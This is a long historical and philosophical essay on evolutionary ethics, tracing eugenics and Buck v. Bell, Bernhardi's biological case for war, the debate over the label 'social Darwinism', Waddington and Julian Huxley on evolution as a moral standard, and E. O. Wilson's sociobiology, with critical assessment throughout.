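Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, wanted people to control selection instead of leaving it to nature. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he counted the relatives of eminent men, found that far more of them were eminent than would be expected by chance, and attributed this mainly to inheritance. But eminent families also pass on money, schooling and useful friends, so the count could not separate heredity from privilege. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the improvement of human stock. He later wrote that nature does this "blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly", whereas people could do it "providently, quickly, and kindly".

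Galton mostly hoped to persuade gifted people to marry early and have large families, though he also wanted to discourage those he considered unfit. He relied on evolution for the claim that a population changes when some members have more children than others. That claim is true, but it doesn't establish which people to encourage. Galton chose them by treating success in Victorian professions as a sign of natural worth. He also had to assume that improving the stock was important enough to guide people's choices about having children. Huxley, who doubted that anyone could identify the unfit, had rejected such schemes in 1894.

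Eugenics programmes needed state power, which Spencer and Sumner distrusted. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) explains that many American supporters of eugenics were reformers who also wanted government to manage the economy. The sociologist Lester Frank Ward, one of Sumner's main opponents, asked in 1891 whether men and women might not "be selected as well as sheep and horses", although he later criticised eugenics. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Virginia passed its own in 1924, and officials there chose a young woman, Carrie Buck, for a test case on whether the law was constitutional.

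Buck had grown up with foster parents in Charlottesville. She became pregnant at seventeen, and later said that their nephew had raped her. The foster parents had her committed to the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, where her mother already lived. Virginia argued that Buck, her mother and her baby, Vivian, were all feeble-minded, a label that officials applied loosely to poor women who had children outside marriage. The evidence about Vivian came largely from a social worker who had seen her at about seven months old and thought she looked "not quite normal". Vivian later made the honour roll at school, and died at eight.

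Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the colony's board and called no witnesses at her trial. He lost and appealed to the Supreme Court. According to Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell*, he argued there that the law denied Buck equal protection. On 2 May 1927 the court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Karst, in *Buck v. Bell 274 U.S. 200 (1927)*, quotes the finding against her, that she was "the probable potential parent of socially inadequate" offspring. A surgeon at the colony sterilised her that October.

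Holmes (1927) wrote the majority opinion upholding Virginia's sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*. He began with the law's stated reasons: the state was supporting many "defective persons" who could safely leave its institutions and earn their own living if they could not have children, and experience had shown that heredity plays an important part in insanity and imbecility. He then argued that since a country may ask its best citizens to die in war, it would be strange if it could not ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He thought it better for everyone to stop the "manifestly unfit" from having children than to execute those children for crime later or let them starve. He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

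Very little of Holmes's opinion in Buck v. Bell depends on evolution. He needed to believe that feeble-mindedness runs in families, but livestock breeders believed such things long before Darwin, and a judge who thought God had created each species separately could have signed the opinion. Only the remark about executing the next generation or letting it starve involves selection. Holmes's other grounds are the cost of keeping inmates, the fear of crime, and a view of what citizens owe the state. His comparison with soldiers is especially weak, because a country does not usually justify conscripting a man by calling him a burden, and Buck had done nothing to put anyone in danger.

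Sterilisation was also a slow way to change the population. Many eugenicists thought feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit the same version of a gene from both parents. If one copy of the gene in 100 is the harmful version, one person in 10,000 has two harmful copies and shows the trait (1/100 × 1/100), while about one in 50 carries a single copy and seems healthy. If the harmful version starts at frequency *q*, and the state sterilises everyone with the trait before they have children, its frequency after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*). The frequency therefore takes 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, to fall from 1/100 to 1/200. The geneticist R. C. Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917, ten years before the court's decision.

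Thirty-one states eventually had sterilisation programmes, many of them using Virginia's wording, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*. Together they sterilised almost 70,000 people, including about 20,000 in California. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

### War as a biological necessity

Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired German cavalry general, applied the struggle for existence to whole nations. In *Germany and the Next War* (1911), he called war "a biological necessity of the first importance". Without it, he thought, inferior or decaying races would choke the growth of healthy ones. He argued that when two nations both believe they are in the right, they must fight because no court stands above them, and that war gives a "biologically just decision". In 1860 Darwin had laughed at a newspaper for claiming he had proved that might is right, a view Bernhardi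 later defended seriously.

Bernhardi's evolutionary premise was that groups compete and some replace others, much as Darwin had said of tribes. But the people of a defeated nation usually survive and have children, as the Alsatians did after Germany annexed Alsace in 1871. Victory in war is therefore a poor measure of fitness, and Bernhardi needed a further premise to make it a measure of justice. His other premises were political. He believed that Germany's growing population needed room, that France and Britain stood in its way, and that Christian morality binds individuals but not states. He took much of his view of the state from the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, and could have argued for war on that basis without mentioning biology.

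Vernon Kellogg, a Stanford biologist, heard a more careful version of this argument during the First World War, when he was helping to run food relief in occupied Belgium and northern France and spent many evenings at the German army's headquarters. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917), he described his talks with officers, above all with a biology professor in uniform whom he called von Flussen. The professor accepted that animals and people help one another, but only within their own groups. He thought that nations, like ant colonies, cooperated internally and fought each other. He concluded that the group with the most advanced social organisation, which he had no doubt was Germany, ought to win for the good of the species and impose its way of life on the others or replace them.

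Kropotkin's example of the ants was therefore used to argue for conquest as well as for mutual aid. The professor also needed a premise linking past struggles to a new war. He had no evidence that armies win because their societies are better organised in any desirable sense, and a country can win because it has more coal.

Kellogg's testimony calls for some caution. He was recalling private conversations and did not name the main speaker. Those conversations had turned him from a pacifist into a supporter of fighting Germany, and he published the book in the year the United States entered the war. His account is good evidence that some educated officers talked this way, but he could not show that such talk had caused the war or that the German government would have acted differently without it.

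Others used selection to argue against war. Leonard reports that David Starr Jordan, a biologist and university president who led the American peace movement, opposed the First World War because it killed the fittest men and left the weaklings at home to have children. But Ward, who championed the welfare state, wrote in 1903 that war had been "the chief and leading condition of human progress". Sumner, now the best-known "social Darwinist" in America, campaigned against war.

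Sumner's *The Conquest of the United States by Spain* attacked the American seizure of the Philippines after the war of 1898. He observed that every great power believes it has a mission to civilise others and laughs at the same claim from its rivals. He objected to any enterprise that begins by telling people, "We know what is good for you better than you know yourself". This is A and B deciding what C must do, on a larger scale. Sumner defended the Filipinos' liberty rather than arguing that a stronger nation was naturally displacing a weaker one, which suggests that liberty had also been his main reason for opposing poor relief. Spencer was just as hostile to militarism, and his ethics ranked warlike conduct as less evolved.

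### The dispute over the label

The American historian Richard Hofstadter popularized the term "social Darwinism" with *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). He described a body of thought that first defended unrestrained business competition, with Spencer and Sumner as its leading figures, and from the 1890s supported imperialism, racism and eugenics. *Social Darwinism Revisited* (Hodgson, 2024) reports that Hofstadter's book sold 200,000 copies between 1955 and 1992.

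Robert Bannister replied in 1979 that much of this was a myth. He argued that most of the evidence for a brutal Darwinian defence of capitalism came from people accusing their opponents of it. Leonard agrees, and adds that businessmen who opposed reform usually appealed to religion, the common good or stories of self-made men. Even the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie is a doubtful example. He wrote that industrial competition ensures "the survival of the fittest", but Bannister notes that Carnegie was discussing the drawbacks of greater efficiency and went on to recommend higher inheritance taxes and large-scale philanthropy.

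Hodgson tested how common the label was by searching about 3.3 million items from 1880 to 1989 in JSTOR, a large database of academic journals. He found only 126 articles or reviews up to 1939 that used the term "social Darwinism" or a close variant, and 37 per cent of these were in English. Most authors used it to attack somebody else, especially nationalists and militarists. He found the term first applied to Sumner in 1933, by the sociologist Bernhard Stern, and first linked to Spencer in 1937. Leonard, writing before this larger search, had dated its first use for Sumner to 1941.

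The label "social Darwinism" had no settled meaning. In 1906 Ward came to a conference session on social Darwinism with remarks about the struggle between races and found that the speakers were discussing eugenics. In 1932 the sociologist Talcott Parsons used the term for any application of variation and selection to social change, whatever its politics. Hodgson thinks that the Great Depression and sympathy for the Soviet Union then encouraged American writers to use the label against defenders of capitalism. Critics used it against sociobiology in the 1970s, and journalists have applied it to subjects as different as Ronald Reagan's budgets and children's baseball.

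Other historians believe that the term "social Darwinism" describes something real. In a 1997 book, Mike Hawkins defined it as a world view. Its holders believed that biological laws govern human beings, that population growth causes a struggle for existence, that useful traits spread by inheritance, that selection produces new species and eliminates old ones, and that all this explains much of human culture. Because these beliefs do not specify a policy, Hawkins could include both free-marketeers and fascists. O'Connell and Ruse (2021), in *Social Darwinism*, also treat it as a tradition, with Carnegie as their main American example and Bernhardi as their main German one. They call Hitler "hardly a regular Social Darwinian", arguing that he did not believe in evolution.

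Hodgson objects that a historian who first decides what social Darwinism means will always find people who fit. Hawkins's definition is indeed broad enough to include the philosophers William James and John Dewey. But every historian has to group ideas under names, such as "medieval", that the people who held those ideas did not use. A definition should pick out people who reasoned in a similar way, and Hawkins's five beliefs do this better than Hofstadter's mixture of biology and free-market politics.

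Counting uses of the term "social Darwinism" cannot settle whether the ideas had influence. People rarely describe themselves by a name their enemies use, so the term would probably be rare even if the reasoning were common. Spencer wrote his chapter on the poor law more than twenty years before the earliest use Hodgson found. Academic journals also leave out most sermons, speeches and staff-college lectures, and a court can authorise thousands of sterilisations without using the term. Hodgson says he concentrated on the term, but accepts that studying the ideas is equally legitimate.

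Counting Darwinian phrases, by contrast, can overstate the influence of Darwin's theory, because people also used them for things that owed nothing to it. Bannister searched newspapers, books and magazines from 1870 to 1900 and found thousands of social uses of "struggle for existence", "natural selection" and "survival of the fittest". He had once agreed with Hofstadter's other critics that such language was rare, but he abandoned that view after the search. However, writers applied the language to opera sets, yoga techniques and women's head-dresses, and a doctor in Buffalo advertised his family medicine as an example of the survival of the fittest.

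To show influence, a historian would need evidence that someone acted differently because of the theory. For example, a legislator might have opposed sterilisation until he read about heredity, or a general might have changed his plans after reading Bernhardi. Such evidence is hard to find. It is easier to find for eugenics, whose supporters cited research on heredity when they drafted laws, than for free markets, which had plenty of defenders before 1859.

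### Why the policies disagreed

The bridge premise of evolutionary ethics is not mistaken just because people have used it to defend cruel policies. If Carrie Buck's sterilisation followed from that premise alone, anyone sure that the state wronged her would have good reason to reject it. But the court also relied on claims about her family, the cost of keeping her and the state's power over her body, and the mistake could lie in any of these.

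These writers disagreed about which policies natural selection supported. Spencer and Sumner wanted the state to leave selection alone, while the eugenicists wanted the state to take it over. Bernhardi thought that selection required war, while Jordan thought that it required peace. The French anarchist Émile Gautier argued in an 1880 pamphlet, *Le darwinisme social*, that Darwin's principles, properly applied, lead to cooperation. Hofstadter concluded that Darwinism was "a neutral instrument, capable of supporting opposite ideologies".

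Some of this disagreement was about facts, which Jordan and Bernhardi could have checked by counting who died in wars and who had children afterwards. But counting could not have settled whether to care more about the health of individuals or the power of nations, and on that question each man seems to have kept the view he started with. The others probably did too. Their policies matched what they already believed about government, property or their own country, and a theory of selection could be made to fit nearly all of those policies.

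There is some direct evidence that Spencer opposed poor relief before he justified his opposition by appealing to nature. His uncle Thomas Spencer, a clergyman, enforced the strict New Poor Law of 1834 in his parish of Hinton. Econlib's *The Coming Slavery* reproduces Spencer's account of the opposition his uncle met from farmers as well as the poor. The uncle also taught his parishioners trades and thrift, and eventually cut the poor rate from £700 a year to £200. *Barack Obama, Social Darwinism, and Survival of the Fittest, Part 3* describes the poor-law chapter of *Social Statics* as essentially an elaboration of the uncle's views. If that is right, Spencer learned his opposition to poor relief from his uncle.

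## Julian Huxley and Waddington: the direction of evolution as a moral standard

By the 1930s few philosophers defended Spencer's view that more evolved conduct is better, which Moore had attacked in 1903. Two British biologists revived a version of it during the Second World War. C. H. Waddington, a Cambridge embryologist and geneticist, published his argument in *Nature* in September 1941. Julian Huxley, a zoologist and the grandson of T. H. Huxley, gave his own in the Romanes Lecture of 1943. Both thought that evolution had a direction that people could use to tell better moral codes from worse ones, though neither admired struggle for its own sake.

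Waddington believed that many educated people no longer thought moral statements could be true or false, and he blamed four movements. Psychoanalysts traced conscience to a child's early sexual feelings about his family. Anthropologists found that moral codes differ between cultures, and Marxists said these codes expressed class interest. The logical positivists, who held that a statement means nothing unless someone could verify it, took "killing is evil" to be a disguised command. Waddington wanted to show that these findings, properly understood, brought ethics within science. According to *Waddington, Science, and Ethics* (2019), the editor of *Nature* asked several prominent people to comment on Waddington's article, and the discussion became a book the next year.

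### Waddington's argument in 1941

Waddington begins with a baby who attacks his mother because she will not feed him. She restrains him, or at least disapproves. Her disapproval rests on the fact that no society could exist if its members never controlled their aggression, though she may not think of it that way. The child absorbs the rule into what Freud called the super-ego, the part of the mind that commands and forbids. Waddington concludes that moral rules come from experience and reflect facts about what societies need. He compares a moral judgment to the statement that a person must have 7 milligrams of vitamin C a day and should have more.

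The rules described so far only keep a society going, but societies also develop, and Waddington thought that moral beliefs help to change them. He denied that anyone needs an outside standard to decide which changes are good. Some cultures may go backwards, but he held that across all cultures together "the real good cannot be other than that which has been effective". He also suggested that later stages of evolution include and go beyond earlier ones, as American culture could include that of the "Red Indian" but not the reverse. He admitted that this example was exaggerated, and it is also unfortunate, since Moore had used the conquest of Native Americans to show that a victory need not be an improvement.

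The philosopher W. G. de Burgh replied with the example of a father whose family has too little vitamin C. The father needs 7 milligrams to stay healthy, but that fact does not settle whether he has a duty to give up his share. Waddington had written that "existence is its own justification", and that people keep their hands out of the fire simply because a burnt hand stops being a hand. But a patient may agree to lose a hand to save her life, so even the advice to protect one's hands depends on what a person cares about.

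Another philosopher, Susan Stebbing, found Waddington's answer to T. H. Huxley muddled. Waddington had said that natural selection is only a matter of how many daughters different females can expect to have, that its results amount to more than bloodshed, and that its course no longer seems too offensive to accept. But if "good" means "in the direction of evolution", evolution could not be morally offensive, no matter how bloody it was. By arguing that it was not too offensive, Waddington was judging it by some other standard.

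A. D. Ritchie, a philosopher at Manchester, pointed out that evolution had also produced Hitler and Himmler, and asked whether a German victory would show the direction of evolution. Waddington could reply that one war is too short to show it. But then people living through the war could not use his standard to decide which side deserved to win.

In a short reply, also called *The Relations between Science and Ethics*, Waddington (1941) wrote that he and his critics agreed on more than some of them had suggested. The following May he defended his theory at a meeting in Cambridge chaired by the philosopher C. D. Broad. In *The Relations Between Science and Ethics*, Broad (1942) divided the theory into a psychoanalytic part and an evolutionary part and could not see how they connected. The gap matters because children acquire a conscience in much the same way whether their society is advancing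 or declining. The psychoanalytic part explains why they feel bound by their society's rules, but it does not show that the rules are good.

### Judging moral codes by their function

Waddington tried to close this gap in *The Ethical Animal* (1960), where he paid more attention to what moral beliefs do. The argument has four steps:

1. Human beings now evolve mainly by teaching, which passes on knowledge and customs much faster than genes can change.
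2. Teaching works only if children are ready to accept what adults tell them, and the process that makes them ready also gives them moral beliefs.
3. The function of moral beliefs is therefore to make this kind of evolution possible.
4. We can compare moral codes by how well they perform that function, using the broad trends of evolution to decide what counts as an advance.

*Waddington, Science, and Ethics* explains the idea by comparing the study of "good" with the study of food. People's tastes differ, but eating has a function, so a nutritionist can say that one diet is better than another whatever the eater prefers. In the same way, Waddington could accept that moral codes differ between cultures and still compare them. He also avoided defining "good" as "more evolved", because each society could keep its own meaning of the word while a biologist judged its whole moral code from outside.

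The comparison with food relies on the fact that nearly everyone wants to be healthy, but a thief may have no interest in human evolution. The first three steps also give no way to distinguish a decent moral code from a vile one. A child who trusts his teachers will learn to denounce his neighbours as readily as he learns to share with them, and in both cases his moral beliefs have helped to pass on a culture. Waddington needs step 4 to prefer one culture to the other, and that step depends on the premise that an advance in evolution is worth having.

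### Julian Huxley's answer to his grandfather

Julian Huxley commented on Waddington's article in 1941. He liked it, but thought its trust in evolution resembled the optimism of Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything is for the best. He wrote that most evolutionary trends either have nothing to do with progress or run against it.

He also tried to explain why duty feels absolute. When one muscle contracts, the nervous system shuts off the muscle that opposes it, and he suggested that a small child's mind shuts out forbidden impulses just as completely. The feeling that duty is absolute was no evidence that the rules were right, and he thought growing up morally was largely a matter of using reason and experience to make that feeling less absolute.

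Julian Huxley therefore had to find the moral standard somewhere else, and he described it in his Romanes Lecture, *Evolutionary Ethics*, fifty years after his grandfather T. H. Huxley gave his. He later printed the two lectures together in *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (1947). T. H. Huxley had set ethics against the cosmic process, but Julian thought the conflict would disappear if people extended the idea of evolution back to lifeless matter and forward to human society.

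Julian Huxley (1946) explained this scheme more fully in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy*, a pamphlet he wrote for the new United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He became the agency's first director-general. In his account, stars change through physical interaction, over something like a million million years. Living things change much faster, by natural selection. Human societies change by tradition, as people choose between ideas, and a major change may now take less than ten years. On this view, the gardener in T. H. Huxley's Prolegomena is using evolution's newest method when he pulls up weeds. But Seth's reply to Spencer applies here too, because an idea of evolution this broad also includes crimes such as burglary.

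Julian Huxley picked out one direction in evolution, which he called progress, as the standard for separating good conduct from bad. Organisms have become more complex, have gained control over their surroundings and have come to depend less on them. Later they developed greater mental powers, and human beings learned to value some experiences for their own sake. He conceded that these trends are not universal. Horses, for example, spent tens of millions of years improving for one way of life, and he thought such specialisation always led to a dead end. He counted a change as progress only if it improved an animal all round and left room for further progress, as the evolution of mammals from reptiles did.

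In the lecture he called this "the most desirable direction of evolution", and concluded that it is right to do whatever helps people realise higher values more fully. He drew the attractive conclusions that people should respect one another's individuality, help it to develop, and build a society that makes further development possible.

### Choosing one trend among many

This argument depends mostly on the word "desirable". Broad reviewed the lecture in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1944. He accepted that knowledge of evolution can help people reach their goals, because it helps them predict the results of their actions, but he denied that it could show by itself which goals are good. For instance, a biologist may be able to say which policies would make our descendants more intelligent, but to recommend those policies she must also hold that greater intelligence is worth what would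 have to be given up for it.

Antony Flew, a philosopher at Keele, took up the question again in *Evolutionary Ethics* (1967). He argued that evolution does not determine which of its trends count as progress, so anyone who chooses one must use a standard he already holds. Julian Huxley's own account supports this, since the fossil record contains both the path taken by the horse and the one that led to human beings, and he rejected the first and approved the second.

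He might have answered that he had a neutral test, because progress never prevents further progress, but nobody can apply that test without already knowing what progress is. If the test requires only that further change remain possible, bacteria pass it, since they have been changing for more than three billion years. The problem is even clearer with the last item on his list, a better understanding of what is valuable, because we have to know what is valuable before we can tell whether our understanding of it has improved.

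His procedure still had some use. A person who already cares about knowledge and freedom can study the history of life to find out what allowed animals to learn more and act more freely. Moore had accepted this use of evolution.

### Whether evolution has a direction

Julian Huxley also claimed that biologists could detect "a direction in evolution as a whole". The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. But most organisms are still microbes, which makes microbes the most successful by number. Plants are the most successful by weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that plants hold about 450 billion of the roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, compared with about 70 billion in bacteria and only 2 billion in animals.

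Ritchie mentioned *Sacculina*, a parasite of shore crabs that is related to barnacles and, like tapeworms, has become simpler. Its larva swims and has legs like those of other young crustaceans. The adult female has no legs or gut, and consists mainly of threads that grow through the crab's body and a sac of eggs outside it. Natural selection favoured these losses because a parasite that feeds through threads in its host's tissues does not need legs or a gut.

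In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained rising complexity without assuming a drive towards it. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have. Its descendants could not become much simpler, but some could become more complex, so the range spread in the only direction open to it. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard ends up in the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall stops him on the other side.

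A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose 16 lineages start at complexity 0, the minimum. At each step a lineage has an even chance of moving up or down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of moving down. The expected numbers are:

| Complexity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two steps | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After four steps | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

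The maximum has risen from 0 to 4 and the average from 0 to about 1.2, but 0 is still the most common value. No lineage ever had a better than even chance of becoming more complex. Someone who followed only the lineage that reached 4 would see what looked like a steady climb.

Biologists can test for a real drive towards complexity by comparing ancestors well above the minimum level of complexity with their descendants. In the 1990s Daniel McShea compared backbones in several groups of mammals this way and found no general tendency for them to become more complex. Other groups do show a drive. In 2008 Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills reported that crustaceans in many separate lineages had evolved more specialised sets of limbs, more often than chance would explain. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have also argued that the parts of an organism tend to grow different from one another even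 without selection, as the pickets of a new fence do when each weathers in its own way.

Biologists therefore disagree about how common such drives are, and partly about what to measure. An animal with many kinds of cells can have a simple skeleton, and some onions have several times as much DNA as a human. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks something like human intelligence was always likely to appear, because crows, apes and dolphins became clever independently. Gould thought that if the history of life ran again, it would probably produce nothing like us. The evidence supports an increase in the maximum complexity of life, and trends within some groups, but does not establish that life in general is heading towards control, independence and awareness.

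### From a trend to a duty

Even if Conway Morris is right, and later research finds a strong drive towards everything on Julian Huxley's list, people could still ask whether to help evolution in that direction. Bacteria in hospitals, for example, have been growing less dependent on an environment free of antibiotics. This trend towards greater independence of the environment is well documented, and doctors are right to resist it because it kills patients.

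Julian Huxley would have said that the evolution of resistant bacteria is not progress, because it does not advance the mind. But that reply assumes that minds are valuable. Someone who values minds has a reason to protect them whatever direction evolution takes, and would have more reason if it tended to make animals stupider.

Huxley called humanity the "sole trustee" of any further evolutionary progress, a role that some writers now expect AI to take over. But a trustee has duties because somebody has put property in his care for another person's benefit, and nobody put evolution in our care. Future people might well have claims on us, but those claims would not depend on whether earlier animals had been growing more complex.

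Huxley summed up human destiny as realising "the maximum progress in the minimum time". A government that took this literally might push aside anyone who slowed it down. Huxley, a long-standing supporter of eugenics, writes in the pamphlet that deliberate eugenic measures could certainly improve people's inherited mental powers. But he also insists on treating every individual as an equal in dignity, and rejects any belief in superior races. That commitment came from UNESCO's constitution, written by countries that had just fought a war against a state that denied it.

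## Wilson's Sociobiology and On Human Nature: ethics drawn from genes

Julian Huxley took his moral standard from the whole history of life, but when Edward O. Wilson tried again to draw ethics from biology in the 1970s, he started from genes. Biologists had by then worked out how selection acts on single genes, and could explain much of the cooperation that Stephen and Kropotkin had attributed to the good of the species.

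An animal that lowers its own reproductive success to raise another's is a biological altruist, whatever its motives. Selection ought to remove such altruists, because they leave fewer young than the animals they help. Darwin had met the same puzzle in the brave man who leaves no children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes biological altruism from psychological altruism, which means caring about others for their own sake. A honeybee that stings a bear is a biological altruist even if she feels nothing. Sitting up all night with a sick friend makes a man a psychological altruist, even if it doesn't reduce the number of his descendants.

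### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the English biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out that a gene can also spread through the relatives of the animal that carries it. Kin selection is selection for helping relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. By what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the recipient gains, both counted in surviving offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene as the helper from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full brothers, because a parent who gave a gene to one son had an even chance of giving it to the other. It is 1/4 for half-brothers and 1/8 for first cousins.

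Suppose that a man who helps a relative has one fewer child as a result, and the relative has three more. If the relative is his full brother, the left side of the rule is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for such help will spread. If the relative is his first cousin, the left side is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene will die out. For the gene to spread, the cousin would have to gain more than eight children.

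The value of *r* depends on how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same version of a gene as the helper. For strangers, *r* is about 0, even though they share nearly all their DNA. This is because a version of a gene spreads only by becoming more common relative to other versions, and helping people at random helps those other versions just as much.

Field studies have supported the rule. Paul Sherman reported in 1977 that Belding's ground squirrels endanger themselves when they call to warn of a predator, and that females, who live near their relatives, call much more often than males, who move away from theirs. But the quantities in the rule can be hard to determine. Hamilton emphasised ants, bees and wasps, whose males hatch from unfertilised eggs and pass on all their genes to every daughter, so that full sisters have an *r* of 3/4. In *A Critique of Sociobiology*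 (1979), the economist Scott Gordon objected that a honeybee queen may mate with as many as twelve males, and that sisters with different fathers have an *r* of only 1/4. If twelve fathers contributed equally, the average would be about 0.29. Selection can still favour stinging, because a worker rarely lays eggs and so gives up little, while the hive may gain a great deal.

### Trivers on help that comes back

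Kin selection can't explain help between people who are not related. Robert Trivers, then a graduate student at Harvard, proposed an explanation in 1971 that he called reciprocal altruism. He imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying unless somebody jumps in. A rescuer runs a one in twenty risk of drowning, and if the rescuer drowns, so does the other man. If the two never meet again, the rescuer has taken that risk for no benefit. But if they later meet with their positions reversed and the second man repays the favour, each has exchanged a one in two chance of dying for a chance of about one in ten (1/20 + 1/20).

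The second man would do better still if he accepted the rescue and later refused to help in return. Selection therefore favours this kind of help only where individuals meet repeatedly, remember one another and stop helping those who cheat. Trivers suggested that friendship, gratitude, guilt and moral indignation had evolved partly to manage such exchanges. His theory gives some reason to expect generosity towards people who might return it, and much less towards people who never could.

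### Philosophers and their limbic systems

Wilson, a Harvard entomologist and authority on ants, gathered these theories into a survey of animal societies in *Sociobiology* (1975). He defined sociobiology as the systematic study of the biological basis of all social behaviour. Most of the book concerns insects, birds and other animals, but he made his boldest statements about ethics in the first and last of its 27 chapters.

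The first chapter of *Sociobiology*, "The Morality of the Gene", begins with the hypothalamus and the limbic system, structures deep in the brain that Wilson treats as the source of love, hate, guilt and fear. He argues that moral philosophers consult these feelings to intuit what is good and evil. Because natural selection built the structures, he thinks explaining ethics requires asking why selection favoured them. Wilson answers that they serve to pass on genes, and that any happiness they bring is incidental.

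Wilson also expected people's feelings to conflict. What is good for a person may destroy the family, and what preserves the family may be hard on the tribe, so selection at these different levels leaves people with divided loyalties. Spencer had forecast that duty and inclination would one day coincide, but Wilson's theory gives no reason to expect this.

In the last chapter of *Sociobiology*, Wilson asked scientists and humanists to consider whether ethics should be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". A passage from the book quoted by Center for Inquiry (1985) goes further, saying that people can decipher the meaning of moral rules only by interpreting the activity of the emotional centres as a biological adaptation. Wilson complained that John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had appeared four years earlier, described "an ideal state for disembodied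 spirits" and neither explained nor predicted what human beings do. But Rawls was trying to say what just institutions would be like, and such an account, like a speed limit, is no worse for failing to predict how people behave.

In *E. O. Wilson as Moralist*, Pope objects that Wilson offers no evidence that philosophers rely mainly on the emotional centres of their brains. Gordon thought the evidence pointed more to the neocortex, which handles most learning and reasoning. He gave the example of Japanese families who moved to North America. Within a generation or two, obligations that dominated people's lives in Japan lost their power over these families and became nearly unintelligible to them, though their genes had hardly changed.

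Still, Wilson had found a weakness in how philosophers argue. They often reject a theory because it conflicts with a strong moral feeling, but seldom ask where the feeling came from. If they learned that it came from natural selection for favouring relatives, they might reasonably trust it less when judging between a relative and a stranger.

### A common gene pool

In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson went from explaining moral feelings to recommending values, the first of which was the survival of human genes "in the form of a common pool". On average, a child carries half of a person's genes, a grandchild a quarter, and a descendant ten generations later about one in a thousand. In *Comparative Social Theory*, a lecture at the University of Michigan, Wilson (1979) added that hundreds of generations from now a large part of humanity will be related to each of us almost equally, and only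 very slightly. He thought that someone who understands this will see how little a family line matters and will care about the whole species, a wider view he called nobility.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer found that Wilson's argument was missing a premise. The fact that our genes came from a common pool and will return to it does not imply that we ought to protect the pool. Someone can accept all of Wilson's genetics and not care what becomes of humanity after they die.

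The genetics may even discourage him from caring about distant generations. Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness matters only when it is above average. If everybody in the far future is equally related to him, a gene that made him sacrifice for them would help rival genes as much as copies of itself, and selection would not favour it. So kin selection gives him less reason to care about those generations than about his own nephews, and he would need the nobility first.

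Putting the survival of the gene pool above everything else also has alarming consequences. Wilson describes a dictator who keeps his people poor, hoards the country's resources, and happens to leave a smaller population in a rich and healthy environment. By Wilson's account, the dictator has raised his people's long-term fitness, and their descendants may regard him as a hero. Wilson presents this conclusion as disturbing, but it would disturb only someone who cares about more than the gene pool. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed the objection by imagining a catastrophe that leaves only a few people alive. If the species will die out unless an unwilling woman has children, a principle that puts the gene pool first requires the others to force her.

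### Genetic diversity

Wilson's second value was diversity in the gene pool. He argued that exceptional ability, so far as people inherit it, depends on rare combinations of many genes. Sexual reproduction forms these combinations and then breaks them up, so a genius can come from an undistinguished family and have ordinary children. Since nobody can tell which families carry the necessary genes, he concluded that it is safest to preserve the whole pool.

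This argument is a good reply to Galton, who had looked for genius among the relatives of eminent men. But it depends on human ignorance, as does Huxley's objection to the administrator in the Prolegomena. *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson*, in The New Atlantis, notes that Wilson wanted to preserve the entire gene pool only for the present. He looked forward to a time of "almost unimaginably greater knowledge of human heredity", when a democratic form of eugenics might become possible.

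The argument also assumes that genius is worth having. The gene pool includes gene variants that cause Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before they are five. Removing these variants would make the pool less diverse, but parents who want this do not seem to be attacking anything valuable. Wilson needs to tell useful variety from harmful variety, and he can do so only by considering what the genes do to people.

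In the Michigan lecture, Wilson extended the argument to other species, which he thought numbered between three and ten million. He hoped to base a better conservation ethic on the pleasure and benefit that future people would get from them. Someone who wants future people to have that pleasure has a strong reason to protect forests, and that reason would be just as strong if selection had given human beings no feeling for forests.

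### Universal human rights

Wilson's third value is rights, which he argued people want because they are mammals. Mammals put their own reproduction first and that of close relatives second, and cooperate further only in return for the benefits of group membership. He suggested that a rational ant would find individual freedom evil. In the Michigan lecture he replaced the ant with civilised termites, whose moral philosophers hold that it is self-evidently wrong for workers to have children and a joy for the sick to surrender their bodies to be eaten.

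Darwin had used the example of bees to show that different instincts would produce a different conscience. Wilson wanted to use this idea to support human rights. He predicted that people would come to accept these rights because power shifts too easily in modern societies for anyone to safely suppress the demand for them, which he called a "mammalian imperative," and because those who benefit from injustice can see the danger. In a passage Gordon quotes, Wilson expected the "raw biological causation" of this demand to be more compelling than any justification contrived by culture.

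If this is right, it gives a nervous ruler a reason to grant rights, but it gives none to a ruler with a loyal army and unarmed subjects, even though those subjects need rights most. Mammals also vary widely in their social behavior. Male lions that take over a pride often kill its cubs. In 1981, three years after Wilson's book, Jennifer Jarvis reported that naked mole-rats, which are also mammals, live in colonies much like those of termites, where one female does the breeding and most of the others work.

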